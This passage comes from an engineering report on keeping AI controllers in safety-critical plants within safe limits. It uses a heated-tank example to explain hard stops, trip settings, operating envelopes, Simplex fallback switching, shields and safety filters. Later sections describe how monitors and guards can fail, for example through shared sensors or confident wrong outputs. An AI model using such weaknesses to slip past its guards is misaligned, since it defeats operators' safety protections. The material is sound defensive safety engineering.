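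Sometimes limits are not enough. CNSC, ONR and NRC say that in some applications, conventional equipment cannot intervene effectively to prevent the consequences of an AI failure. In others, the consequences may be so severe that an operator would find it very hard to justify using AI. Adelard suggests considering whether the AI could instead have less autonomy, so that people keep adequate control. AI that is too risky as a controller might be acceptable as an adviser, provided operators have time to question its advice.

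### Do limits remove the reason for using AI?

Adelard recognises an objection to bounding. AI is most valuable for tasks where nobody can specify the right answer in advance. A guard that is simple enough to trust cannot identify the right answer either, so it has to block every answer outside a region that engineers know to be safe, possibly including some of the best ones. If the guard could compute the right answer, the operator would not need the AI.

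This objection largely does not apply to optimisation tasks, because the guard only has to keep the AI within a set of safe answers, not identify the best one. Adelard gives the examples of reducing temperature swings while a plant changes from one state to another, and planning a robot's movements to put less stress on its parts. Similarly, if the tank's AI system saves electricity by choosing when to heat, and the useful temperatures are all well below 200 °C, the relay does not reduce the saving. If the AI system chooses badly, it wastes some electricity.

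This reply would be weaker if the process worked best just below 200 °C, because the operator would have to choose between frequent shutdowns and a cooler tank than the process needs. It also helps little when no simple measurement separates safe outputs from unsafe ones, as when AI has to decide whether a shape in a camera image is a person. Adelard thinks an operator is also unlikely to be able to justify an AI system whose optimisation brings only a marginal improvement on some inputs, particularly if the system introduces significant new hazards.

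### How reliable does the tank's hard stop have to be?

Suppose the tank's operator decides that overheating is tolerable if it happens no more than once in 20,000 years of operation on average. The engineer assumes that once a year the AI system requests heating that would take the liquid past 200 °C without protection.

Two devices protect against overheating. One is the hard stop, which consists of the thermometer and the relay that cuts the heater. The other is a relief valve, which lets vapour out of the closed tank at a set pressure. As the liquid boils, the escaping vapour carries away heat and keeps the temperature below 200 °C. The valve works independently of the hard stop and fails 1 time in 100.

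The tank overheats only if the AI system makes an unsafe request and both devices fail:

overheatings per year = unsafe requests per year × chance that the stop fails × chance that the valve fails

With the numbers filled in, the equation is 5/100,000 = 1 × *P* × 1/100, where *P* is the stop's probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails when it is needed. Solving for *P* gives 5/1,000, so the stop may fail at most 5 times in 1,000 demands. Without the valve, the limit would be 5 failures in 100,000 demands.

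IEC 61508, the general international standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, sorts such requirements into four safety integrity levels. It uses one measure for devices that have to act no more than once a year and another for devices that act more often.

| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure on demand (one demand a year or fewer) | Dangerous failures per hour (more than one demand a year) |
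|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

A stop that fails 5 times in 1,000 demands is in the second band. Without the valve, the stop would have to be in the fourth, which is much harder to achieve. The level also determines how rigorously engineers have to design and check the device, so a low probability of failure alone is not enough.

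The weakest number in this calculation is the assumed rate of one unsafe request a year from the AI system. That rate is exactly on the boundary between the standard's two measures, so at two requests a year the other measure would apply. ONR suggests that extra protection may be appropriate during commissioning and early operation, until the operator understands the risks better. For the tank, that would give the operator time to count the unsafe requests.

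Now suppose that the AI system is much worse than the engineer assumed and makes 100 unsafe requests a year, or about one every four days. The same formula would allow the stop to fail only 5 times in 100,000 demands, which is in the fourth band even with the valve in place. But the formula no longer describes what happens. It treats each request as a separate gamble, whereas a relay that breaks stays broken until someone repairs it. If there is one request a year and the operator tests the relay every year, the test will often reveal the fault before a request does. If there is a request every four days, the next request will almost always come first. Nearly every breakdown of the stop therefore leads to a missed stop, so what matters is how often the stop breaks:

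overheatings per year = dangerous breakdowns of the stop per year × chance that the valve fails

To keep the chance of overheating to 5 in 100,000 per year with the same valve, the stop may fail dangerously at most 5 times in 1,000 years. A year has 8,760 hours, so this is about 5.7 dangerous failures in 10 million hours, which again puts the stop in the second band.

If the AI system becomes 100 times worse, causing 100 requests a year instead of one, the relay only has to be about twice as reliable. A relay that breaks at a steady rate and is tested every year is broken, on average, for half a year before the test reveals it. With one request a year, the relay can break about once in 100 years and have a 5 in 1,000 chance of being broken when the request comes. With 100 requests a year, it can break once in 200 years.

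The second formula does not include the number of unsafe requests, so it is useful to an engineer who cannot give the AI system a failure rate, or who follows the advice of ONR and the Environment Agency and gives the system no credit. If the stop meets the hourly figure, the target is met whether the AI system makes 100 unsafe requests a year or 1,000.

It holds only if someone notices the first missed stop and repairs the relay. If nobody does, 100 requests a year will reach a valve that fails 1 time in 100, and the tank will overheat about once a year. Frequent use may also wear out the relay and raise its failure rate. Both formulas multiply the two devices' figures, which is valid only if the devices fail independently. A maintenance mistake that disabled both the stop and the valve could make overheating far more likely than either formula predicts.

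Meeting the target shows that the risk is tolerable, but under the ALARP test the operator must also reduce the risk further wherever that is reasonably practicable. For example, if a heater too weak to overheat the tank costs little and can still do the job, the operator should fit it.

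## How are the limits of an operating envelope set?

The previous calculation showed how reliable the tank's hard stop has to be, but not the temperature at which it should act. Cutting the power at 200 °C is too late, because the liquid keeps warming for a while afterwards, while cutting it at 100 °C keeps the tank safe but never lets the liquid get hot enough to be useful. To set an envelope, an engineer has to decide which quantities need a limit and then choose a value for each.

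### What can an engineer limit?

| Limit on | Example on the tank |
|---|---|
| Inputs | The AI system controls the heater only while every reading is within the range of its training data |
| Physical state | The liquid stays between 150 and 185 °C |
| Size of output | The heater's power never exceeds a set cap |
| Rate of change | The power rises gradually, not in a jump |
| Cumulative effect | The heater uses no more than a set amount of energy in any hour |
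| Time | The AI system runs the heater only while staff are on site |
| Place | The tank stays in an empty yard, away from the canteen |
| Means to act | The heater is small, and the AI system has no connection to the relay |

Real systems combine several of these. UNECE, the United Nations commission that publishes international vehicle rules, limits cars with automated lane keeping to 130 km/h. It also tells manufacturers to aim for no more than 1 m/s² of extra sideways acceleration during a lane change. Adelard's examples are geofencing, which uses satellite positioning to keep a vehicle inside a permitted area, and interlocks that restrict valve positions in a cooling system.

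Cumulative limits are easy to forget because each action looks harmless by itself. In the glovebox scenario from the 2023 pilot, every movement of the robot arm might be acceptable while the work as a whole produced too much radioactive waste. ONR and the Environment Agency therefore suggest a separate monitor to detect when the work produces more waste than the operator expected.

The best quantity to limit is often the one closest to the harm. A limit on the liquid's temperature covers every sequence of heater settings that could overheat the tank, including those nobody thought of. A cap on the heater's power does this only if it is so low that the tank can never reach 200 °C. But a temperature limit depends on a working thermometer.

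### Why the envelope has to fit inside two regions

The operating envelope is the overlap between Adelard's safe and effective regions. For the tank, the effective region sets the lower temperature limit at 150 °C, because the AI system has no training data from colder liquid. An ordinary thermostat can warm the tank to 150 °C before the AI system takes over. The safe region sets the upper limit at 185 °C.

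Fitting inside only one region is not enough. An AI system trained on data from a hotter plant might hold the liquid at a steady 205 °C, which would be effective but dangerous. One working in cold liquid might switch the heater on and off erratically, which would be safe at first but could overheat the tank and trigger the hard stop more often.

The effective region is harder to map, partly because an AI component can fail at isolated points between successful tests. Test results also depend on how often each input occurs. Suppose nearly all the test readings for the tank were between 170 and 180 °C. A good average score would then be weak evidence of how well the AI system performs at 155 °C. If the operator later ran the tank mostly at 155 °C, every reading would still be inside the band, but the test results would no longer describe the system in use.

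Adelard therefore wants operators to specify the expected distribution of inputs as well as their limits. When an AI system moves to a new phase of operation, ONR and the Environment Agency advise operators to assume that the old training data are inadequate unless they can show otherwise. For these reasons, an engineer can rely more on the boundary of the safe region, which depends on the physics of the tank, than on the boundary of the effective region.

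### Conditions that a machine can check

Developers of self-driving vehicles use the term operational design domain (ODD) for the conditions in which they designed a system to work. It overlaps with the operating envelope, but mostly concerns the vehicle's surroundings. Khastgir (2020), in *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)*, a British specification, divides these conditions into three groups:

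- Scenery, which does not move, such as roads, junctions and traffic lights.
- Environmental conditions, such as rain and other weather.
- Dynamic elements, which move, such as traffic and the vehicle itself.

A vague ODD covers a wide range of conditions. If a developer lists "motorways" without further detail, the system has to cope with every type of motorway in the specification, including those with active traffic management.

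Limits can also depend on one another. In one of Khastgir's examples, a vehicle may travel at up to 70 mph in dry weather but only 40 mph in rain. This is less restrictive than a fixed limit of 40 mph, but something has to detect the rain reliably.

Some conditions are much harder to detect. Suppose a vehicle's cameras work properly only in good lighting. A light sensor can measure brightness, but a bright scene may still contain glare that hides a pedestrian or a shadow that looks like an obstacle. Adelard says that deciding whether an image meets such a condition is far more complex than comparing a number with a limit, and may be infeasible with current technology. A developer could train a second AI system to recognise unfamiliar images, but that system would also depend on training data and be about as hard to assure. Adelard advises against relying heavily on such detectors.

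It suggests several alternatives:

- Replace the condition with a stricter one that a machine can check. For a robot in a warehouse, "good lighting" might become "all the lamps are on and the blinds are closed". This rules out some sunny days on which the robot would have worked well.
- Change the surroundings, for example by installing more lamps and a sensor that confirms they are bright enough.
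- Change the input, for example by increasing the contrast of dark images.
- Allow only inputs that engineers have already tested. This is the strictest option, and it gives up most of the benefit of AI, which is its ability to handle new cases.

Khastgir's specification requires an automated driving system to monitor the conditions in its operational design domain (ODD), but does not set requirements for that monitoring. The British standards body has since turned the specification into guidance on an international standard that grew out of it (BSI, 2025). The final draft of that standard, ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2022), does not cover monitoring requirements either. A developer can therefore follow the format in Khastgir or the ISO draft and still write down a limit that nothing on the vehicle can detect.

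### How much room does a stop need?

The tank's temperature is easy to measure, so the remaining task is to choose the trip setting, the reading at which the hard stop acts. The liquid can get hotter than this reading for three reasons:

- **Sensor error.** The thermometer may read up to 2 °C too low.
- **Delay.** The heater stays on for 4 seconds after the liquid reaches the trip setting, while the thermometer responds and the relay opens. At full power the liquid warms by 0.5 °C per second, so this adds 2 °C.
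- **Stored heat.** The heating element is hotter than the liquid. After the power goes off, it warms the liquid by another 5 °C.

The engineer subtracts all three from the limit:

trip setting = limit − sensor error − (fastest rate of rise × delay) − rise after the stop acts

For the tank, this is 200 − 2 − (0.5 × 4) − 5 = 191 °C. If the thermometer shows 191 °C, the liquid may be at 193 °C. It reaches 195 °C before the heater goes off, and the stored heat takes it to 200 °C. If the limit is a minimum, the engineer adds the three allowances instead of subtracting them.

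The formula does not depend on the AI system behaving sensibly. The heater can warm the liquid by at most 0.5 °C per second, whatever setting the AI system chooses.

The AI system's own band ends at 185 °C, which is 6 °C below the trip setting. If the heater is at full power when the liquid reaches 185 °C, and the AI system turns it off at once, the stored heat takes the liquid to 190 °C without triggering the stop. With a smaller gap, ordinary control would keep triggering it. Even with this gap, the stop may trigger unnecessarily if its thermometer reads more than 1 °C too high, which interrupts the process but does no harm.

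If the engineer fits a heater with half the power, the liquid warms half as fast and the element stores half as much heat. In the last column, the original heater warms a half-full tank. The liquid warms about twice as fast as in a full tank, and the same stored heat raises its temperature twice as much.

| | Original heater, full tank | Half-power heater, full tank | Original heater, half-full tank |
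|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor error | 2 °C | 2 °C | 2 °C |
| Rise during the delay | 2 °C | 1 °C | 4 °C |
| Rise from stored heat | 5 °C | 2.5 °C | 10 °C |
| **Trip setting** | **191 °C** | **194.5 °C** | **184 °C** |

The weaker heater allows a wider envelope. Its trip setting is 3.5 °C higher, so the operator could raise the top of the AI system's band by the same amount, to 188.5 °C. With the original heater, eliminating either the thermometer's error or the delay in stopping would allow an increase of only 2 °C. However, the tank takes longer to warm up with the weaker heater.

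A limit can fail when a condition it depends on changes. If the tank is half full and the stop is still set at 191 °C, the liquid could reach 207 °C if the relief valve also failed. The engineer can lower the stop to 184 °C for every liquid level, but that temperature is inside the AI system's band, so the band would have to shrink too. Alternatively, the engineer can keep the stop at 191 °C and add a limit on the liquid level, with a gauge that keeps the heater off unless the tank is full.

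Speed limits for automated cars follow the same reasoning. A car must be able to stop within the distance its sensors can detect, so UNECE ties the maximum speed of a lane-keeping system to its detection range, assuming the car brakes at 5 m/s².

| Maximum speed | Minimum detection range | Distance needed for braking alone | Distance left for reacting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 46 m | 28 m | 18 m |
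| 130 km/h | 150 m | 130 m | 20 m |

The last two columns follow from the standard formula for braking distance, speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration). At 60 km/h, the car covers the remaining 18 m in about 1.1 seconds. At 130 km/h, it covers 20 m in just over half a second, so the faster car needs a quicker reaction as well as better sensors. A manufacturer whose sensors have a range of only 46 m can still sell the system, but only for speeds up to 60 km/h.

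These figures assume a good road. If a slippery surface halved the car's deceleration, a car at 60 km/h would need about 56 m to stop, even with an instant reaction. Sensors with a range of 46 m would then detect an obstacle too late. UNECE therefore requires the system to reduce its maximum speed when its actual detection range or braking gets worse. After each start, the system must also confirm its range by detecting at least one object at the declared distance or farther.

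### How do nuclear plants set their limits?

US reactor licences include technical specifications, which are limits and other requirements that come from the plant's safety analysis. For example, if the analysis assumes that the coolant pressure never exceeds 1,325 pounds per square inch, the NRC makes that figure an operating limit. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Technical specifications* separates several kinds of requirement that are easy to confuse on a simple machine.

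| US technical specification | Purpose | Equivalent on the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Safety limit | Protects a physical barrier that holds in radioactive material | 200 °C |
| Limiting safety system setting | Makes automatic protection act early enough to prevent the plant from passing a safety limit | The trip setting of 191 °C |
| Limiting condition for operation | States the minimum equipment and conditions for running the plant | A full tank and a working relay |
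| Surveillance requirement | Checks that equipment still works and that the plant stays within its limits | The yearly relay test |
| Design feature | Records parts of the design whose alteration would significantly affect safety | The size of the heater |

The consequences differ too. If a reactor passes a safety limit, the operator must shut it down, find the cause and wait for the regulator's permission to restart. If a limiting condition is not met, the operator must shut the reactor down or follow a remedy that the specifications allow. A low liquid level in the tank would be a reason to stop heating until someone refilled it. A temperature above 200 °C would mean that the protection had failed, so the operator would have to investigate before using the tank again.

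Newer rules in the Code of Federal Regulations also call for limits on how much radioactive material a reactor system contains. These limits, like the use of a smaller heater, reduce the system's capacity to cause harm.

Nuclear engineers leave room below a safety limit much as the tank's engineer does, but they had to learn how much to leave. The International Society of Automation (ISA, 2000) describes early trip settings that were exactly equal to the limit in the technical specifications. Others were so close to the end of an instrument's scale that drift, a gradual change in its readings, moved the setting off the scale and disabled the trip. This would happen on the tank if the thermometer could not show more than 192 °C and drift moved the trip point from 191 to 193 °C.

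Current guidance is stricter about what counts as a reasonable allowance. NRC's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021) endorses a standard under which engineers should be 95% confident that the allowance for each random error covers at least 95% of cases. If they have too little data, they must use a bounding estimate and record their reasons. Up to one error in 20 may still be larger than an allowance that meets this standard, so the allowance is not an absolute worst case.

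The method of adding up errors also matters. NRC gives the example of an instrument whose maker expects it to drift by 0.25% of its scale every six months, in a plant that recalibrates it every two years. Two ways of estimating the total drift give different results:

- Multiplying by four gives 1%.
- Taking the square root of the sum of the squares, √(4 × 0.25²), gives 0.5%.

On a tank thermometer with a 200-degree scale, the estimates would be 2 °C and 1 °C. The 1 °C estimate is reasonable if the drift in each six-month period is random and unrelated to earlier drift. If the thermometer drifts steadily in one direction, the engineer needs the 2 °C estimate, which would use up the tank's whole allowance for sensor error. Regulators and industry have debated which method to use.

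A trip setting can be calculated correctly and still be set wrongly on the plant. When US operators introduced formal programmes for calculating trip settings, they found conflicts between the calculated values and those in their calibration procedures. A technician who followed such a procedure could set an instrument to the wrong value.

### Deriving limits for a robotic glovebox

The tank has one obvious hazard, but when a robot handles many objects, engineers first have to work out which limits they need. *Implementing autonomy in nuclear robotics* (Mulvana, Marsland and colleagues, 2024) describes how a team led by the UK Atomic Energy Authority began this work for a robotic glovebox, which was also a test case in the 2023 pilot. The glovebox and its two robot arms were real, but the AI that would control them was hypothetical. The AI would use cameras to find a radioactive sample, then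 cut, clean and package it.

The team followed a method from the University of York for building safety cases for autonomous systems:

1. **Describe the setting.** The team listed the conditions inside the glovebox, the things the robot could do by itself and the situations it might meet. A change to one list often forced changes to the others.
2. **Examine each decision.** For every point at which the robot had to choose, the team listed its options and compared the true state of the glovebox with the state that the AI system might have inferred. A hazard can arise when these differ, as when the system treats a blocked path as clear.
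3. **Rate the outcomes.** The analysis produced a large number of possible outcomes, so the team used a severity scale to separate those that could hurt someone from those that were merely inconvenient.
4. **Write requirements that prevent the serious ones.** Engineers then decide whether hardware or the AI system should meet each requirement.

In one scenario, the arm carries an object towards its mounting frame and does not stop. The collision could damage the frame and breach the glovebox. The team required that the arm "shall maintain safe separation" from the frame while it travels. In another scenario, the arm grasps a radioactive object with the wrong tool attached, which could damage the object or spread contamination. The team required the arm to have the correct tool before it grasps anything.

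Neither requirement is a hard limit yet. "Safe separation" needs a distance, which an engineer could calculate in the same way as the tank's trip setting, by adding the error in the arm's measured position, the distance the arm travels before the brakes act and the distance it then needs to stop. The calculation also has to allow for the largest object the arm might carry.

Something also has to measure the separation. Mulvana and colleagues note that this requirement could fall on the machine-vision system, which is itself AI. A limit that relied on that system would not be independent of the AI's mistakes. But the frame does not move, so a conventional controller could store its position and use sensors in the arm's joints to work out how close the arm is.

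The tool requirement is harder to separate from the AI. A simple electronic tag could identify the tool, but the correct tool depends on the object, which the AI system identifies. If it mistakes a radioactive sample for something harmless, the wrong tool may pass the check. Mulvana and colleagues kept object classification in their analysis partly because misclassification could affect other tasks.

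Operators can control the lighting, humidity and pressure in the sealed glovebox, so the team had fewer conditions to analyse than it would for a robot in an open building. The team still narrowed its study to four tasks because analysing everything would have taken too long, and the safety case was only about 40% complete when the paper appeared. The method had no way to confirm that the list of conditions was complete, so the team relied on peer review. If the reviewers also missed a hazard, there would be no limit to prevent it.

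The method also allows for smaller envelopes, called reduced operating domains, that apply after a fault. For example, if one camera failed, the arm might be allowed to return to its resting position but not to cut anything. Engineers have to work out these envelopes in advance by asking what the system would lose with each failure.

Mulvana and colleagues expect a safety case for the AI to roughly double the time an organisation initially spends on safety assurance. The analysis also showed that simple, predefined automation could replace many of the autonomous decisions, which would remove the need to set limits on them.

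They conclude that this process has to start before engineers choose the hardware, although they admit that few nuclear projects start from scratch and that theirs did not. Once the arm and the glovebox exist, changing to a weaker arm or a stronger container may cost too much, and engineers then have to rely on limits that must detect a problem and act in time.

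## How are the limits enforced while the system runs?

The simplest designs for enforcing the limits are pieces of hardware that don't monitor what the AI system is doing, while the most complex recalculate the permitted actions many times a second. The complex designs generally leave the AI system more freedom, but they depend on more assumptions.

### Physical restrictions, caps and interlocks

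The weak heater is a physical restriction. It cannot overheat the tank because, at some temperature below 200 °C, the tank loses heat as fast as the heater supplies it. This assumes the tank stays as it was when the engineer did the calculation. If someone later wraps the tank in insulation to save electricity, the same heater might take the liquid past 200 °C.

An output cap is a circuit between the AI system and the heater. It passes on any request below the cap and replaces anything higher with the cap itself:

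power = min(requested power, cap)

This works only if the AI system has no other connection to the heater and the cap is low enough. With the tank's original heater, a 60% cap only delays overheating, because the liquid still warms by 0.3 °C per second.

An interlock prevents two conditions from occurring together. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), a tutorial on these designs, gives the example of a lift that cannot move while its doors are open and whose doors cannot open while it is moving. The gauge that keeps the tank's heater off unless the tank is full is also an interlock. An interlock needs a working sensor, and it covers only the combinations that somebody thought of.

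Guards can need interlocks too. Auto GCAS, which automatically pulls F-16 fighters away from the ground, must not activate during aerial refuelling, when a sudden manoeuvre could endanger both aircraft.

### Switching to a fallback controller

The Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s, gives the plant two controllers and a switch. One controller is the AI system. The other is a fallback controller, which is simpler and which engineers have verified. At each step:

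1. The AI system proposes an action.
2. A monitor works out whether the fallback controller could still keep the plant safe afterwards.
3. If it could, the switch lets the action through. If not, the fallback controller takes over.

The monitor has to check whether the plant is recoverable, because a plant can still be within its limits when it is too late to keep it there. A car travelling at 60 km/h needs 28 m to stop if it brakes at 5 m/s². If it is 20 m from a wall, it has not hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash.

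*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines the recoverable states, *R*, as those from which the fallback controller can keep the plant in *R* for ever without breaking a limit. The switching condition is then:

switch to the fallback controller if *x*′ is not in *R*

Here *x*′ is the state the plant would be in one step after the AI system's action. A simpler monitor, which makes no prediction, shrinks *R* by the farthest the plant can move in one step and switches as soon as the plant leaves the smaller region.

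The tank's fallback controller is an ordinary thermostat, meant to keep the liquid below the relay's setting of 191 °C. After the thermostat cuts the power, stored heat can warm the liquid by another 5 °C, so the recoverable states are those below 186 °C. If the monitor checks once a second, the liquid can warm by 0.5 °C between checks, so the thermostat has to take over by 185.5 °C. Switching at 185 °C, the top of the AI system's band, leaves a margin of 0.5 °C. A thermometer error could easily use up that margin, but the relay would then stop the heater well before 200 °C.

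Finding *R* is much harder for an aircraft or a walking robot. Engineers can calculate it in advance, but for complicated machines the calculation may be intractable, or its result may be so cautious that it rules out most of the useful states. Alternatively, the monitor can simulate the fallback controller's response at every step. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, this is usually feasible, but the prediction becomes more sensitive to noise the further ahead it extends.

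With simulation, a system can also use an unverified fallback controller. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces proof in advance with checks at run time. The fallback controller keeps proposing plans that end in a safe state. If a new plan fails the check, the machine follows the last plan that passed. In one case study of simulated groups of F-16 aircraft, this provably prevented collisions even though the neural networks in control sometimes gave unsafe commands.

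The switch also needs a rule for returning control to the AI system. Suppose the thermostat cuts the power at 185 °C and returns control as soon as the liquid cools to 184.9 °C. If the AI system then requests full power again, the two controllers will alternate rapidly and wear out the relay. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) warns that rapid switching can also make a machine unstable, even when each controller is stable by itself, and requires the fallback controller to keep control for a minimum time. The tank's engineer could instead make the AI system wait until the liquid has cooled to 175 °C, or until a person resets the switch.

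Simplex assumes that a suitable fallback controller exists. Adelard doubts that there will often be one, because operators choose AI for tasks that conventional systems cannot do, and expects control to pass to a person in most cases. Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues are more hopeful in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023), because the fallback may not have to do the same job. A reduced capability to "limp home" may be enough. The thermostat, for example, saves no electricity but keeps the tank safe. Whether such a fallback exists depends mostly on the plant's safe state, which the next section discusses.

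*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes the design as the last layer of protection for vehicles and robots that use large language and vision models.

### Blocking forbidden actions

When a Simplex switch operates, the AI system loses all control, whereas a shield blocks only the actions that could lead to a violation and lets the system choose among the rest. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues developed shields for AI that learns by trial and error, which might otherwise have to cause accidents to learn to avoid them (*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, 2017).

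Their example is a 100-litre hot-water tank in which the AI system opens and closes the inflow valve. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change. The inflow is between 1 and 2 litres per second when the valve is open, and the outflow is always between 0 and 1. Software turns these facts into a shield as follows:

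1. It combines the rules with the model of the tank to make a game with 602 states. One player chooses the valve position, and the other chooses the inflow and outflow, as unhelpfully as the model allows.
2. It finds the states from which the valve player can always avoid breaking a rule.
3. In each of those states, it forbids every action that might lead out of them.

The resulting shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, a limit derived from the other rules rather than written by hand. Three seconds of inflow can add 6 litres, so opening the valve at 94 litres could bring the tank to the forbidden 100.

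Engineers can put the shield before the AI system, where it supplies a list of permitted actions, or after it, where it replaces forbidden ones. A shield placed after the AI system also works with a finished system that was never designed for one. If the AI system ranks several actions by preference, the shield can pick the highest-ranked safe one.

The model can be imprecise, but it must include the real tank's worst-case behaviour. If the pipe could actually deliver 3 litres per second, opening the valve at 93 litres could add 9 litres and flood the floor, even with the shield working as designed.

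### Making the smallest correction

Some actions vary in degree, so a guard can reduce them instead of refusing them. A safety filter does this by finding the permitted action closest to the one the AI system requested. The usual method uses a control barrier function, *h*, which measures the margin left before a limit. It is positive within the limit, zero at it and negative beyond it. For the tank, with the relay's setting as the limit, *h* = 191 − *T*, where *T* is the liquid's temperature.

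The mathematics goes back to the 1940s, when Nagumo showed that a system stays within a limit if *h* is never falling at the moment it equals zero. That is awkward to enforce, because the rule applies only when the margin has already gone. The version that Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) describe in *Control Barrier Functions* applies everywhere. In its simplest form, which *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) also uses, it is:

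d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*

This inequality means that the margin may lose no more than a fixed fraction, α, of what is left each second. The filter sets the power *u* to the value that minimises (*u* − requested power)² while satisfying the inequality. If the request already satisfies it, the filter changes nothing.

For the tank, leave aside stored heat and heat losses, so that full power warms the liquid by 0.5 °C per second and lower settings warm it in proportion. Let α be 2% per second. The inequality becomes:

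0.5 × *u* ≤ 0.02 × (191 − *T*)

At 180 °C the margin is 11 °C, so the liquid may warm by 0.22 °C per second. If the AI system requests 80% power, which would warm the liquid by 0.4 °C per second, the filter cuts the power to 0.22 ÷ 0.5 = 44%. At 190 °C the filter would allow only 4%. Below 166 °C it never intervenes, because even full power satisfies the inequality. If the AI system requests full power continuously from 180 °C, the margin halves about every 35 seconds but never reaches zero.

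The engineer can choose a different α. At 10% per second, the filter would allow full power up to 186 °C and then cut it sharply. That interferes less with the AI system but leaves less room for errors in the model.

Here is what each design would do if the AI system requested 80% power at each of two temperatures. The shield in this comparison forbids any heating at 185 °C or above.

| Design | At 180 °C | At 185 °C |
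|---|---|---|
| Weak heater | 80% of its small power | 80% of its small power |
| 60% cap | 60% | 60% |
| Interlock on the liquid level | 80% if the tank is full, otherwise off | 80% if the tank is full, otherwise off |
| Simplex switch | 80% | Off, and the thermostat takes control |
| Shield | 80% | Off, but the AI system keeps control |
| Safety filter | 44% | 24% |

The filter's guarantee depends on the model of the heater and on the action affecting the margin immediately. In the real tank, electricity warms the heating element first and the liquid later. Similarly, braking changes a car's speed immediately but its position only afterwards. The solution is to choose an *h* that accounts for this delay. For the car, *h* combines distance and speed so that it reaches zero when the car is just able to stop in time. For the tank, *h* would include the heat stored in the element as well as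 the liquid's temperature.

At least one available action must also satisfy the inequality. If the liquid reached 192 °C, the margin would be −1 °C, and the inequality would require the liquid to cool by at least 0.02 °C per second. The most the heater can do is switch off, so if the tank then cools more slowly than that, no setting satisfies the inequality and the filter needs a backup, which here is the relay.

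A filter can also keep a machine safe but prevent it from finishing its task. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) shows that a system whose controller would have reached its goal can get stuck somewhere else once a filter is added. For example, a robot may drive straight at a pillar that stands in front of its destination. The filter stops it short of the pillar, but the controller keeps steering it in the same direction, so it stays there.

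*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* compares the designs in a simulation of a vehicle that always requests full acceleration towards an obstacle. The Simplex versions allowed full acceleration and then switched to full braking, while the filters eased off earlier and were slightly more cautious. The tutorial says filters eliminate chatter, meaning rapid jumps in the output. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) says the opposite, that safety filters chatter, and favours Simplex for machines with little computing power. Whether chatter occurs probably depends on the implementation, so an engineer should test for it with either design.

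### What can a monitor detect?

Every design from the interlock onwards needs a monitor. Adelard distinguishes three types:

- An environment monitor checks that the AI system's inputs and surroundings are within the range for which engineers designed it. On the tank, it checks that the liquid is between 150 and 185 °C and that the tank is full.
- A health monitor checks the AI system's internal state for signs of uncertainty or strain.
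- A behaviour monitor checks the AI system's outputs against fixed bounds, such as a maximum power or a maximum rate of increase.

One device can do more than one of these jobs. For example, a geofence restricts where a vehicle goes and so keeps it in surroundings it can handle.

A behaviour monitor that receives only the AI system's outputs can miss dangerous ones. A request for 80% power is sensible at 155 °C but dangerous at 190 °C, so the monitor must also receive the temperature. Fenn and colleagues add that if the AI system works faster than the monitor, the monitor may compare an output with a reading from a different moment.

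Health monitors give the weakest evidence about whether a decision is right. Developers can train a model to report its own confidence, calculate a score from the strength of its output, or test whether the output stays the same when the input changes slightly. In nearly every case the score comes from the AI system or depends on its outputs, so it shares the weaknesses it is meant to reveal. Fenn and colleagues point to the worst case, in which the AI system is wrong but confident. This can happen when an input differs from the training data or an attacker has designed it to mislead. A guard that intervenes only when confidence is low would not stop the wrong decision.

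Simple health checks still help catch ordinary faults. The AI system can send a regular "heartbeat" signal, and the thermostat takes over if the signal stops. This detects a crashed computer but not a bad decision.

A monitor that is too sensitive can also undermine safety. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot indicated that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off, and they would then lose its protection.

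### How independent does the guard have to be?

If the tank's hard stop and relief valve fail independently, as the earlier calculation assumed, the chance that both fail is 5 in 100,000. If one in ten of the stop's failures has a cause that also disables the valve, that chance rises to about 55 in 100,000, even though neither device has become less reliable.

The same reasoning applies to the AI system and its guard. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If the same fault also stops the monitor or the fallback controller from working correctly, the system is unprotected. Engineers therefore try to separate the AI system from its guard in several ways.

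**Sensors.** If the relay used the AI system's thermometer and that thermometer stuck at 170 °C, the AI system might keep heating and the relay would never open. A second thermometer is cheap and avoids this problem, so a separate sensor is clearly preferable for a simple quantity such as temperature. The choice is harder for a car or aircraft that relies on cameras. Fenn and colleagues describe a design in which the monitor has its own sensors, but report other researchers' objection that the main system's sensors will surely be better, so the monitor should use those. Shared sensors give the monitor better data but allow one fault to affect both systems, so neither option is satisfactory for recognising pedestrians.

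The relay should need power to keep the heater on, so that the heater turns off if the relay loses power. If the relay needed power to switch the heater off, it could lose its supply while the heater still had one, and would then be unable to switch the heater off.

AI systems usually process raw readings before using them, for example by filling in missing values. If the monitor uses the processed readings too, and the code replaces a missing temperature with 20 °C, both systems will register a hot tank as cold. The shared code then needs the same rigorous checks as the monitor, so having a separate monitor does much less to reduce the checking work.

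If the same people write the software for both the AI system and the guard, they may build the same misunderstanding into both, such as treating a half-full tank as full. Separate teams make this less likely, but not if both work from the same faulty specification.

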